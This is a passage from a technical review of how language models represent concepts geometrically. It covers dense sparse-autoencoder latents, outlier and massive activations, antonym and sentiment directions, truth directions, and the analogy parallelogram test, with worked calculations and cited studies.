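| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine above 0.75 with that direction |

Position and part of speech are core concepts. Every token has a position, and predicting a full stop depends on how long the sentence has run. The first letter of the next token is also relevant everywhere, but only because the model produces tokens. Few people would call it, or the model's uncertainty, a core concept.

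The context latents stand for different concepts in different texts. In one text, the two latents of a pair were active on facts about casinos and on the search for a buyer. In another, they were active on healthcare and on a press conference. The researchers steered the model along such pairs and asked another language model to judge which of the two topics the continuation fitted. For the pairs where steering worked best, the judge couldn't tell which topic fitted in 2–5% of cases when it saw examples from the same text, but in 53–80% when the examples came from elsewhere. These directions may work like a slot that holds the current topic. If so, a broad direction can have large activations because the slot is always in use, even though none of the individual topics is common.

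At layer 25, a late layer, 20% of the dense latents were initial-letter latents, and 40% had encoders that lay partly along directions that have little effect on the unembedding's output. If these groups don't overlap, more than half of the layer's dense latents have little to do with what the text is about.

Good–bad isn't among the six groups. This is only weak evidence against good–bad having large activations, because Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. Good–bad is the leading component of the semantic axes in Kozlowski and Boutyline's study, but they compared these axes only with one another, so we can't tell how large good–bad is relative to sentence position.

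Dense latents, even those active on a third of all tokens, apparently don't always account for much of the variance either. One pair lay mostly along the first principal component of the activations, but the others had little of their length in even the top five components.

### Word frequency and vector length

Words are easier to count than concepts, so most direct measurements compare a word's frequency with the length of its vector. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) first made this comparison for features in a variant of Elhage and colleagues' toy model. Some features were active much more often than others, but their values when active all came from the same range, 0 to 2, so any difference in vector length was due to frequency.

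With strong weight decay, the network represented the most frequent features with vectors of length about 1 and dropped the rest. When Liu and colleagues used a modified rule that pulls every vector towards length 1, the network kept all the features. The lengths fell into two groups, above 1 for the more frequent features and slightly below 1 for the rarer ones. The vectors for the frequent features also overlapped less with one another.

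Frequency therefore made vectors only slightly longer. The modified rule penalises any length other than 1, so it may have hidden a larger effect. The longer group could also contain up to about $m^2/2$ features in $m$ dimensions. If the same held for a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, over 8 million features would fit into that group, so being in it would be weak evidence that a concept is core.

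For real language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its unembedding vector as the direction. No token in the four model families they examined had a vector of length zero, so the models represent all of them, but the paper reports lengths and frequencies separately. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) plots vector length against token frequency for OLMo-1B, a small open model. Unembedding vectors were longer for more frequent tokens, up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, and then shorter again for the most common tokens. These lengths were measured early in training, after 20 billion tokens, when the input vectors' lengths had hardly changed from their random starting values.

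One explanation for the decline is that the most common words say little about their surroundings. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) relates the squared length of a word's vector to

$$\mathrm{KL}(w) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid w) \log \frac{P(c \mid w)}{P(c)},$$

where $P(c)$ is the overall frequency of word $c$ and $P(c \mid w)$ is its frequency near $w$. This is zero for a word whose neighbours are the same as those of any other word, and "the" comes close to that. As an example, suppose 1% of all words are about medicine. A word that raises the share to 50% nearby has a KL of about 1.6 if we distinguish only medical words from others, and one that raises it to 2% has a KL of about 0.004. If squared length is proportional to KL, the first vector is 20 times as long. The relation held approximately in RoBERTa and Llama 2, when the researchers measured length from the word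 with the least informative context.

This fits the co-occurrence view, in which the length of an offset depends on how strongly an attribute affects the surrounding words. It counts against the idea that broad concepts have long vectors, because a word that can appear anywhere gives little information about its context.

Frequency also seems to have its own effect. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) separated the effects of frequency and context in an older kind of model by replacing some occurrences of a word with made-up words. These had the same typical neighbours as the original but different frequencies, and their vectors differed in length. At equal frequency, the vectors of the original words still kept roughly the same order from shortest to longest, as one would expect if context matters too.

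These results are about the vectors at the beginning and end of a model, and they may not carry over to the middle. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) found that common tokens were close to the centre of the activations in the lower layers of three models and rare ones were further out, but the effect faded towards the upper layers. Common words are also not the same as broad concepts, since a review can be favourable throughout without containing the word "good".

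### Which concepts a sparse autoencoder finds

SAEs let researchers look at concepts instead of words, but how often a concept comes up also affects whether an SAE learns a latent for it. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100–200 concepts in each category. They counted how often each concept's name appeared in data similar to the SAEs' training data, and looked for a latent dedicated to each concept.

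In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below one over the number of latents that were ever active. The largest SAE had about 12 million of those, so the threshold was somewhat less than one mention in 12 million tokens. An SAE would need around a billion active latents to have an even chance of including a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens. Claude's training data was very similar to the SAEs', so it is unclear whether rare concepts are missing only from the SAEs or are also weaker in the model. The model can still have a concept that lacks its own latent, because several more general latents can together pick out a specific thing.

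The threshold is a problem for comparing density with activation value across a dictionary of latents. An SAE is trained to reduce squared error, and a concept's contribution to that error depends on both its density and its value. Suppose the SAE learns a latent for a concept only if the concept's mean square is at least 0.1. A concept with a density of 0.1 then needs a value of at least 1, and one with a density of 0.001 needs a value of at least 10. Because the SAE would miss rare concepts with weaker activations, rare latents would have larger activations than common ones even if the model had no such relation between density and value. This is a guess about how SAEs select concepts, since Templeton and colleagues measured only frequency, but it follows fairly directly from the loss.

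### Variance is a poor guide to use

We could measure every feature's variance exactly and still not know how much the model relies on it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), researchers trained networks to compute both an easy and a hard property of the input. The easy property accounted for much more of the variance in the networks' activations, although the task required both. When the networks were trained on the hard property first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. According to *Representation biases* (2025), which discusses these experiments, properties that are more common in the training data have a similar advantage. A feature can therefore have more variance because it is more common, without being more useful.

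Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, an example they call somewhat cherry-picked. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal had the greatest effect on the answer. The latents for the Los Angeles Lakers and California ranked 70th and 97th by activation, but both were among the five with the greatest effect.

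### Outlier dimensions

Some coordinates of the residual stream are much larger than others on almost every input. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to three of these coordinates often dominated the cosine similarity between two activation vectors in models such as BERT and GPT-2, but weren't the ones that mattered most to the models' behaviour. Rescaling every coordinate to the same spread largely stopped these few from dominating the similarity.

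More recent models have them too. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked at the last layer of eight models. They called a coordinate an outlier if its median size over 50,000 passages was among the top 1% of all activations in the layer. They then set these coordinates to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly. The results for five of the models were:

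| Model | Outlier dimensions | Average size, in standard deviations above the mean | Accuracy | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 8.8 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 9.8 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 11.9 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 17.2 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 29.1 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed the accuracy by more than 0.1%, so in most models the outliers do affect the predictions. They make the model more likely to predict common words. When the researchers kept only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B and set the other 5,084 to zero, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

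This is perhaps the best example here of something broadly relevant having a large activation, since a preference for common words helps on nearly every token. But the two models with the largest outliers lost almost no accuracy without them, perhaps partly because those models also had the fewest outliers. In OPT-13B, multiplying the outliers by a token's unembedding vector gave contributions to the token's score that roughly cancelled out.

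Researchers don't agree on why outliers form. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links their size in BERT and RoBERTa to how often a token occurs in the training data. Caples and Neuhaus discuss a hypothesis from Anthropic that Adam, the usual training algorithm, causes outliers because it scales the updates separately for each coordinate. If this is right, some large coordinates are a side effect of Adam, and there is no reason to expect core concepts in them.

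### Massive activations

Outlier dimensions are large on most tokens. *Massive activations* are far larger but occur in only a few coordinates, on only a few tokens. These tokens are largely the same ones that typically attract attention regardless of their meaning. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists those as the first token, punctuation, line breaks and function words such as "the" and "of".

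Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these activations arise. One or two early MLP blocks produce them, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In an early block of Llama 2 7B, the output in an affected coordinate is approximately

$$\lambda\, (s \cdot \tilde h)^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the rescaled residual stream vector that the block reads, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is very large. All the affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they become large together. Because of the square, a token with a tenth of the alignment gets only a hundredth of the output.

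Almost any token aligns with $s$ when it comes first in a text. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text, and this map pushes it towards $s$. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position.

Newer papers differ on the details. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, attribute the jump to a single layer in each model, where the normalisation before the MLP and the MLP itself both amplify the token. After that layer in Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector stayed almost the same whatever the text was about. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), a single coordinate of the MLP block's input acts as a switch, and an explanation published earlier in 2026 applies to only a few models. None of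 these accounts attributes the size of the activation to a concept in the text.

Massive activations are useful because they give many attention heads a nearly constant vector to attend to by default. Before each block reads the residual stream, RMSNorm rescales the vector to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. If a vector has 4,096 coordinates, two of which are 1,000 and the rest 1, rescaling changes the two large ones to about 45 and the others to about 0.045. Almost nothing of the token's meaning remains, so the attention heads receive nearly the same vector every time. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compare this vector to a built-in parameter of the model.

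The size of these activations hardly affects prediction, however. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a model with 7 billion parameters and measured perplexity, for which lower is better. The standard version had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Training without weight decay raised these to 12,275 and 10.4. Adding extra normalisation after each block lowered them to 520 and 9.8, and a variant of that design had a largest activation of 92 and a perplexity of 10.0. A model can evidently learn to do without massive activations, although a model already trained with them may well depend on them.

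Such large values can also dominate an estimate of variance. A coordinate that reaches 3,818 on one token in a thousand has a mean square of about 14,600. If 4,096 other coordinates each have a mean square of 1, their total is only 4,096. The first principal component would then mostly indicate whether a token comes first in a text or is punctuation.

### Large directions that the output hardly reads

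A large part of the residual stream's length near the output can lie along directions that the unembedding maps nearly to zero. Some of the dense latents in Sun, Stolfo and colleagues' study have encoders that lie partly along such directions. At layer 25, 0.4% of latents had encoders with at least a fifth of their length in the ten directions that the unembedding shrinks most, and three quarters of those latents were dense.

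These directions don't favour any particular next token, but they can make the model less certain. They add length to the vector, so RMSNorm shrinks everything else in it by more. For example, if one token's score is 4 points above the only other candidate's, its probability is 98%. If the extra length halves all the scores, the gap is 2 points and the probability falls to 88%. When the researchers removed one such pair of latents, the predictions became more certain, and the effect was much smaller if they held the RMSNorm scaling fixed. The size of the activation therefore affects how confident the model is, not which concept it has recognised.

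### Separating breadth from effect

We can't tell from these measurements whether a broad concept has a larger activation than a narrow one that matters equally to the prediction. The two must matter equally for a fair comparison because a narrow concept often has to change the prediction more when it applies. To raise a word's probability to 50%, the model must increase its log-odds by 2.9 if the word starts at 5%, but by 9.2 if it starts at 0.01%. A concept that makes rare words likely might therefore need a larger activation just because the words are rare.

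The effect can be estimated in the way Templeton and colleagues do it. If $g$ is the gradient of the relevant log-odds with respect to the residual stream, the effect of feature $i$ is approximately

$$f_i\, (g \cdot w_i).$$

A large value along a direction that later layers respond to weakly can have the same effect as a small value along a direction they respond to strongly. We could compare the length of $f_i w_i$ between concepts that have very different densities but similar effects on the tokens where they apply. It would be better to find the directions from labelled text than from an SAE, which may have missed weak, rare concepts. It would also help to leave out first tokens and punctuation.

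Training small models on altered text would give cleaner evidence. One could add an artificial attribute to half of the documents in one training set and to one in a thousand in another, and have it shift the odds of the same words by the same amount. If the activation is the same size in both models, core concepts are large only in their share of the variance. If it is larger in the model trained on the more common attribute, breadth itself makes activations larger. It could also be smaller in that model, because a feature that is active on half of all tokens interferes with everything else, and training would favor a small activation if the model can still read it accurately.

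## Whether opposite poles share a direction

Antonyms have similar vectors in many language models. The co-occurrence view predicts this, because opposites tend to appear in the same contexts, but the similarity is hard to reconcile with the view that antonyms are the two ends of an axis. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, call this the distributional paradox of antonyms. Treating each word's vector as a sum of parts resolves the paradox, because two words can share most of their parts and still be exact opposites in one.

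### How similar antonyms are

*A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) compared the cosine similarities of antonym pairs with those of synonym pairs in several kinds of word embedding, and the two distributions looked much the same. This fits a definition Luisto quotes from the linguist M. Lynne Murphy, in which antonyms share all their contextually relevant properties except one.

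Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, took the token vectors of 11 transformers, mostly BERT and its relatives, before the first layer and sorted each model's vocabulary into 40 clusters. Antonyms in the same cluster had cosines of about 0.65–0.75, and antonyms in different clusters about 0.40–0.50. Some of that gap comes from the method, since clustering groups words whose vectors are close. In BERT, two arbitrary tokens have an average cosine of 0.42, so a value of 0.45 means very little there, whereas in the small model MiniLM the average is 0.01.

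Within each cluster that contained at least two antonym pairs, Korun also looked for an axis between opposites. The spread along the main direction of the antonym differences averaged 0.87–1.11 times the cluster's radius, depending on the model. This is limited evidence for such an axis, because unrelated words can produce a similar spread. If four unrelated words lie at distance $r$ from the cluster's centre in mutually perpendicular directions, the difference between any two is about $1.4r$ long, and the main direction of the differences for two separate pairs has a spread of at least $r$. Each model also had only 3–11 clusters with enough antonym pairs.

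Antonyms are easy to identify from a large model's activations when both words appear in a sentence. Diera and Scherp put pairs of words into sentences such as "Consider A and B together" and trained linear classifiers to identify the relation between them. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at the best layer was 98% for antonyms but only 74% for synonyms. The classifier used activations from the whole sentence, which could already reflect a comparison of the two words, so this result doesn't show how the words' own vectors are arranged. Prefixes may also have helped with pairs such as "ability" and "inability".

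There is probably no single direction for oppositeness in general. In earlier work that Luisto reviews, the property that separates two antonyms varies from pair to pair. "Hot" and "cold", for example, differ in temperature, while "tall" and "short" differ in height. In Luisto's tests, logistic regression distinguished antonym pairs from synonym pairs with 47–52% accuracy, which is about chance, while a small neural network reached 64–85%.

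However, the failure of a linear classifier would prove little if its input were the difference between two word vectors. Even if all antonyms differed along one common axis, "hot" minus "cold" and "cold" minus "hot" would lie at opposite ends of it, with the much smaller differences between synonyms in the middle. The classifier would still fail, because no flat boundary can put both ends on one side and the middle on the other.

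### Hot and cold as a sum of parts

A made-up example shows how similar words can have exactly opposite positions on an axis. Let

$$\text{hot} = t + p + u_1, \qquad \text{cold} = t - p + u_2.$$

Here $t$ represents being about temperature, $p$ the polarity (hot rather than cold), and $u_1$ and $u_2$ what is specific to each word, such as the spiciness of hot food or the illness called a cold. All four vectors are at right angles to one another. $t$ has length 3 and $p$ has length 1.

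| Length of $u_1$ and $u_2$ | Cosine of "hot" and "cold" | Cosine after removing $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.42 | −0.10 |

In every row, a layer that takes the dot product with $p$ gets exactly 1 for "hot" and −1 for "cold". This holds even in the last row, where the two words are nearly at right angles once the shared topic is removed. The angle between two antonyms therefore depends mostly on the lengths of the shared and word-specific parts, and is weak evidence of whether the model has a polarity axis.

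A single pair is also a poor way to find the axis. The difference between the two words is $2p + u_1 - u_2$, and when $u_1$ and $u_2$ have length 3, its cosine with $p$ is only 0.43. Averaging the differences of $n$ pairs that share $p$ but have unrelated word-specific parts raises the cosine to

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{4 + 18/n}}.$$

This is 0.83 for ten pairs and 0.98 for a hundred. Kozlowski and Boutyline used ten pairs for each of their axes. The pairs have to share a polarity, so "boiling" and "freezing" would help to find the temperature axis, but "tall" and "short" would not.

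On this picture, the co-occurrence view explains $t$ and the axis view describes $p$, so both can be right about "hot" and "cold".

### Antonyms in a sparse autoencoder

SAE latents offer a different way to measure the angle, since a latent for sadness should respond to sad text in general and not just to one word. Gemma Scope is a collection of SAEs that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models. In one experiment, researchers searched Gemma Scope's automatically written latent labels at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B for 20 pairs with opposite meanings. Where several latents had suitable labels, the researchers compared every combination.

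The average cosine for these antonym pairs was close to that of 20 random pairs, for both encoder and decoder vectors. As a check on the method, the researchers compared each latent's encoder vector with its own decoder vector. Those cosines averaged about 0.72 at layer 10 and 0.76 at layer 20, so the method can produce values well above the near-zero cosines found for antonyms.

They also searched the whole dictionary for the most opposed decoder vectors. One pair at layer 10 had a cosine of −0.99, and its labels described the word "Great" in titles and the conversion of measurements. Another pair had a cosine of −0.92, with labels describing cooking and baseball. Some of these labels may be wrong. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that latents active on many tokens often come in antipodal pairs. An automatic label for such a latent may miss what it tracks.

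The "happy" and "sad" latents can have a cosine near zero even if the model has a perfect polarity axis. If the SAE has one latent for moods in general and others for polarity, the "happy" and "sad" latents contain only the word-specific parts, which are at right angles. If they also contain the polarity part, their cosine is −0.1 in the example above, and an experiment with 20 pairs could easily miss an effect of that size.

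The researchers then added or subtracted the decoder vectors of a "happy" and a "sad" latent while the model answered "How are you?". GPT-4o judged 20 responses for each combination.

| Change to the activations | Happier | Sadder | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "happy" | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Add "sad" | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Subtract "happy" | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Subtract "sad" | 3 | 0 | 14 |
| Subtract "happy" and add "sad" | 0 | 12 | 6 |
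| Subtract "sad" and add "happy" | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Add both | 5 | 2 | 11 |

The remaining responses changed from one mood to the other. Subtracting "happy" made the text sad in 2 cases, adding "sad" in 8, and doing both in 12. Subtracting "hot" removes temperature as a topic and reverses the polarity, so it shouldn't have the same effect as adding "cold". Subtracting "hot" from "cold" cancels the topic and doubles the polarity, while adding the two words cancels the polarity. The steering results fit this pattern, but the difference between 8 and 12 out of 20 could easily be chance.

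The experiment has other weaknesses. It covers few pairs from one family of SAEs, and it relies on language models both to select latents and to score the text. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* also cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data from different starting weights can learn substantially different latents. An angle measured in a single SAE might therefore change if the SAE were retrained, so a better study would repeat the measurement over several training runs.

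### Latents that can be negative

Latents in an ordinary SAE can't be negative, so the SAE needs two latents to represent both ends of one axis. This may hide the fact that the two are opposites. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* shows this split on artificial data with eight axes in a plane, each with two mutually exclusive features at opposite ends. A non-negative SAE with 16 latents learned one direction per feature. An SAE that allowed negative values needed only eight latents, and the sign of each showed which end was active.

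However, splitting alone can't explain the Gemma Scope result. If happiness and sadness were two ends of one axis, a non-negative SAE should have learned two latents with nearly opposite decoder vectors, and the cosines would have been near −1 instead of near 0.

Allowing negative values has had mixed results on real activations. On four language models, Zhu and colleagues' signed SAE, AbsTopK, reconstructed activations more accurately than two non-negative SAEs at most sparsity levels. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the opposite on real activations and suggests that differences in training may be responsible. On synthetic data, switching to AbsTopK reduced the error by around 30–40%.

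A lower error wouldn't show that the two ends of a latent have opposite meanings. Zhu and colleagues' latent for "man" and "woman" is an appealing example, but *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* includes a more systematic check. Two language models judged 150 signed latents from Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. For each latent, they read 12 passages from either end, without knowing which SAE the passages came from, and classified the relation between the two ends.

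Only 2 of the 135 latents with a consensus verdict had ends with opposite meanings. One of these ran from concrete, countable nouns to abstract plural ones. The judges called the two ends unrelated in 64% of cases, about the same as the 65% for random pairings of latents. The share judged unrelated was 59% for AbsTopK and 63% for nearly antipodal pairs of latents in a non-negative SAE. The judges could make at least partial sense of both ends for only 36% of the signed latents, so they may have missed some oppositions, but they probably didn't miss most of them.

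The paper's explanation is that SAE training pairs the features that most strongly exclude each other, regardless of meaning. This resembles the minimal-interference view, in which unrelated features that never occur together can share a line with little interference. It is less clear whether the language model itself puts these features on the same line or SAE training does.

A small calculation slightly supports the first possibility. Suppose two features are equally strong and equally common, never occur together, and have a cosine of $-c$ in the model. One signed latent can capture a fraction $(1+c)/2$ of their combined squared length, while a non-negative latent that represents only one of them captures $1/2$. If the two directions are at right angles, sharing a latent gains nothing. An SAE should therefore tend to pair features that already point away from each other in the model, although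 a slightly negative cosine that arose by chance might be enough.

The two ends of a signed latent had opposite effects on the model's predictions. The researchers set each latent to a strongly positive value and then to a strongly negative one, and compared how the next-token log-probabilities changed. The correlation between the two sets of changes averaged −0.83 across the signed latents they tested. For random directions it was 0.35–0.49, because both changes just made the predictions worse. So the two ends of a direction can have opposite effects on the model even when they have no nameable relation to each other.

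### Sentiment as a signed direction

Good and bad are a better test case than arbitrary latents, because people can label a text as positive or negative. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Using made-up film reviews, they estimated the direction in five ways, including taking the difference between the average activations for positive and negative adjectives. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73–0.99 with one another and at most 0.02 with a random direction.

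The direction also worked for words that had not been used to define it. Tigges and colleagues projected tokens from ordinary web text onto it and asked GPT-4 to classify them as negative, neutral or positive. Most words at one end were negative, most at the other end were positive, and most in the wide region between were neutral. For the most extreme 0.1% of tokens at either end, GPT-4's classification matched the token's position in 78–89% of cases, depending on how the researchers had estimated the direction. In Pythia-1.4B, a direction fitted to English adjectives gave sensible values on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French.

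To test whether the model uses the direction, they replaced an activation's value along it with the value from a text of opposite sentiment and left everything else unchanged. The table shows how often this reversed Pythia-1.4B's preference between a positive and a negative word.

| Direction | Made-up reviews | Phrases from real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised to change the prediction | 100% | 53.5% |
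| Difference between averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

Optimising a plane or a three-dimensional subspace instead of a single direction gave lower figures on the real reviews, 49.0% and 39.4%. This gave no sign that sentiment needs more dimensions, but the researchers fitted these subspaces to few examples, and the larger ones may have overfitted. Given the gap between 100% and 53.5%, the single direction may still miss parts of sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern and adds that a concept vector can vary with the data and the fitting method.

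One signed feature is hard to distinguish from two features with opposite directions. If "positive" and "negative" are never active at the same token, both descriptions give the same activations. The descriptions differ for mixed text. A review that praises the acting and condemns the plot could have a value of zero on a single signed axis, like a review that expresses no opinion. A model that can distinguish these reviews must use something besides that axis.

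### Emotions need more than one axis

Arousal is an obvious candidate for the extra dimension in emotions. Psychologists often describe emotions by *valence*, meaning how pleasant they are, and *arousal*, meaning how agitated they are. Grief and rage are both unpleasant but differ in arousal, so a second axis can separate emotions that have the same valence.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared maps of emotions in two models with human ratings of valence and arousal. The match was statistically significant in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral 7B. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), joy and gratitude lay opposite sadness and grief along the valence axis. Positions in the fitted subspace correlated at 0.97 with valence ratings and 0.87 with arousal ratings. These figures probably overstate how well the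 axes match human judgement, because the ratings came from the model itself and covered only 27 emotions.

Centring the vectors doesn't create much opposition by itself. If 27 vectors of equal length add up to zero, the average cosine between pairs is −1/26, or about −0.04. A strong opposition between joy and sadness would therefore need another explanation. With only two words, centring is enough, because two vectors measured from their own midpoint always point in opposite directions.

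Part of the valence axis is present in the token embeddings, before the first layer. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that valence in the embeddings correlated with human ratings at about 0.48–0.51 in all six model variants. At a later layer, the correlation was 0.71–0.78. The correlation for arousal rose from 0.13–0.18, which was not statistically significant, to 0.36–0.67. If word counts determine a model's initial arrangement, as the co-occurrence view suggests, they produce a moderate valence axis that the layers then make clearer.

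### Negation and truth

The sentiment direction also responds to negation. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 examples such as "Don't doubt it", in which a negative word has a positive meaning in context. Between the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small, the negated word's value along the direction changed sign in 78–100% of the examples, depending on how they estimated the direction. The typical size of the change ranged from 44% to 107% of a complete reversal. Later layers can evidently move a word from one side of the axis to the other, which is difficult to explain if "good" and "bad" are only fixed word vectors.

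An incomplete reversal may be correct for graded opposites, since soup that isn't hot may be lukewarm. In ordinary logic, though, a statement that isn't true is false, so one might expect a single direction to separate true statements from false ones, whether or not they contain "not".

A second direction can complicate this. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $\pi$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the relevant part of the activation is

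$$\tau a + \tau\pi\, b,$$

with $a$ and $b$ at right angles. The product $\tau\pi$ is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both statements about Paris and Germany. So $b$ could record whether the place and the country belong together, regardless of what the sentence claims about them.

The step from false to true is $2(a+b)$ for affirmative statements and $2(a-b)$ for negated ones. If $a$ and $b$ are equally long, these steps are perpendicular, and a direction fitted only to affirmative statements can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If $b$ is longer, that direction gives the wrong answer on negated statements. Fitting a direction to equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $b$ and recovers $a$.

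Marks and Tegmark studied how well truth directions carry over from affirmative to negated statements. Bürger and colleagues proposed two directions of roughly this kind to explain why truth directions sometimes fail to carry over. If they are right, true and false can be exact opposites along $a$ even when a direction estimated from the wrong mix of sentences doesn't show it.

### Attention heads that produce antonyms

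Some attention heads turn a word into its opposite. When a head attends to a token, it multiplies that token's vector by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at another position. A study of 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters applied these matrices to 108 words from 54 antonym pairs and checked which of the 108 words each head's output made most likely. In Pythia-1B, one head's top word was the correct antonym for just over 60% of the words. Some of its errors were reasonable, such as "soft" for "loud".

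Judging by plots of the results, 11 of the 13 models had such a head. In the two exceptions, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the best heads instead favoured every word of the same category. Experiments that removed heads only partly supported the interpretation. In only two of the four models tested, removing the head with the best antonym score did the most damage to antonym prediction.

In the earlier example, such a head could be applying a matrix that keeps $t$, reverses $p$ and drops the word-specific part, which turns "hot" into $t - p$. The dot product of this vector is 10 with "cold" and 8 with "hot", so "cold" scores higher. If the head also kept $u_1$, "hot" would score 17 and "cold" 10, so the head must drop or suppress the original word. A head in Pythia-2.8B does lower the score of the word it reads. A matrix that only keeps $t$ would favour all temperature words equally, like the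 heads in the two small models.

The largest eigenvalues of the antonym heads' matrices were mostly negative real numbers. A negative eigenvalue means that the matrix reverses some direction, as the example requires for $p$. But any matrix that swaps two vectors also reverses the difference between them, so a head that had memorised each pair separately would have negative eigenvalues too. Trying to change the model's behaviour by manipulating the reversed directions gave inconclusive results. Antonym heads therefore show that models can compute opposites, but not whether different pairs share an axis.

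### Opposites at one token and in one passage

Whether hot and cold exclude each other depends on how much text the vector describes. At the word "soup" in "hot soup", at most one of them normally applies, so a single signed axis can represent both without losing information, much as in the antipodal code of Elhage and colleagues. But a weather report can mention a hot day in Madrid and a cold one in Oslo. If the vector at the final full stop has to summarise both, they would cancel out on a single signed axis, as would the opposing opinions in the mixed film review.

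Tigges and colleagues found that models summarize sentiment at commas, full stops and names, which have no sentiment of their own. When Pythia models classified real film reviews, removing the sentiment direction at every token eliminated 76% of their above-chance accuracy, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%. Storing sentiment at names could help a model keep two people's opposite attitudes separate, since each name has its own vector.

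A model can also keep both poles in one vector if their directions aren't exactly opposite. Suppose a summary contains heat with value $f$ along $t + p$ and cold with value $g$ along $t - p$, so the two directions share $t$ and differ in the sign of $p$. The total is $(f+g)\,t + (f-g)\,p$. If $t$ and $p$ are at right angles, a later layer can read $f+g$ and $f-g$ separately and recover both values. A report with equal amounts of heat and cold gives $2f\,t$, and one with neither gives zero.

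With the lengths from the example, the two directions have a cosine of 0.8, so the poles look similar but remain distinct. The difference between them is vulnerable to interference because $p$ is only a third as long as $t$.

An experiment could compare a model's vectors at the end of passages that mention only heat, only cold, both or neither. If the model represents heat and cold only as opposite ends of one axis, the vectors for "both" and "neither" should be similar. If they differ along a direction that also separates temperature words from other words, heat and cold share a topic direction as well as an axis.

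## Whether parallel concepts are separated by the same offset

The *parallelogram test* checks whether the step from "man" to "woman" is the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen", so that adding it to "king" gives "queen". The test requires the steps to have equal length, which Park and colleagues' definition by counterfactual pairs does not. Only the co-occurrence view predicts equal lengths in general.

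### How word embeddings pass the test without a shared offset

An analogy has the form $a : a^* :: b : b^*$, such as man : woman :: king : queen. The test computes $x = b + (a^* - a)$ and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with $x$. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) calls this method 3CosAdd. The usual version excludes the three input words from the possible answers. This matters because $x$ often lies closest to one of them, according to *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026). *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) reports that the closest word is usually $b$, so without this rule, "king" plus the step from man to woman would give "king".

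A short calculation shows why. Give all word vectors length 1, and call the two offsets $o_a = a^* - a$ and $o_b = b^* - b$. Then

$$x \cdot b^* - x \cdot b = o_a \cdot o_b - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert o_b \rVert^2.$$

"Queen" ranks above "king" only if this is positive. If the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must be above 0.5. *Analogies minus analogy test* concludes that the offsets in the standard tests aren't similar enough.

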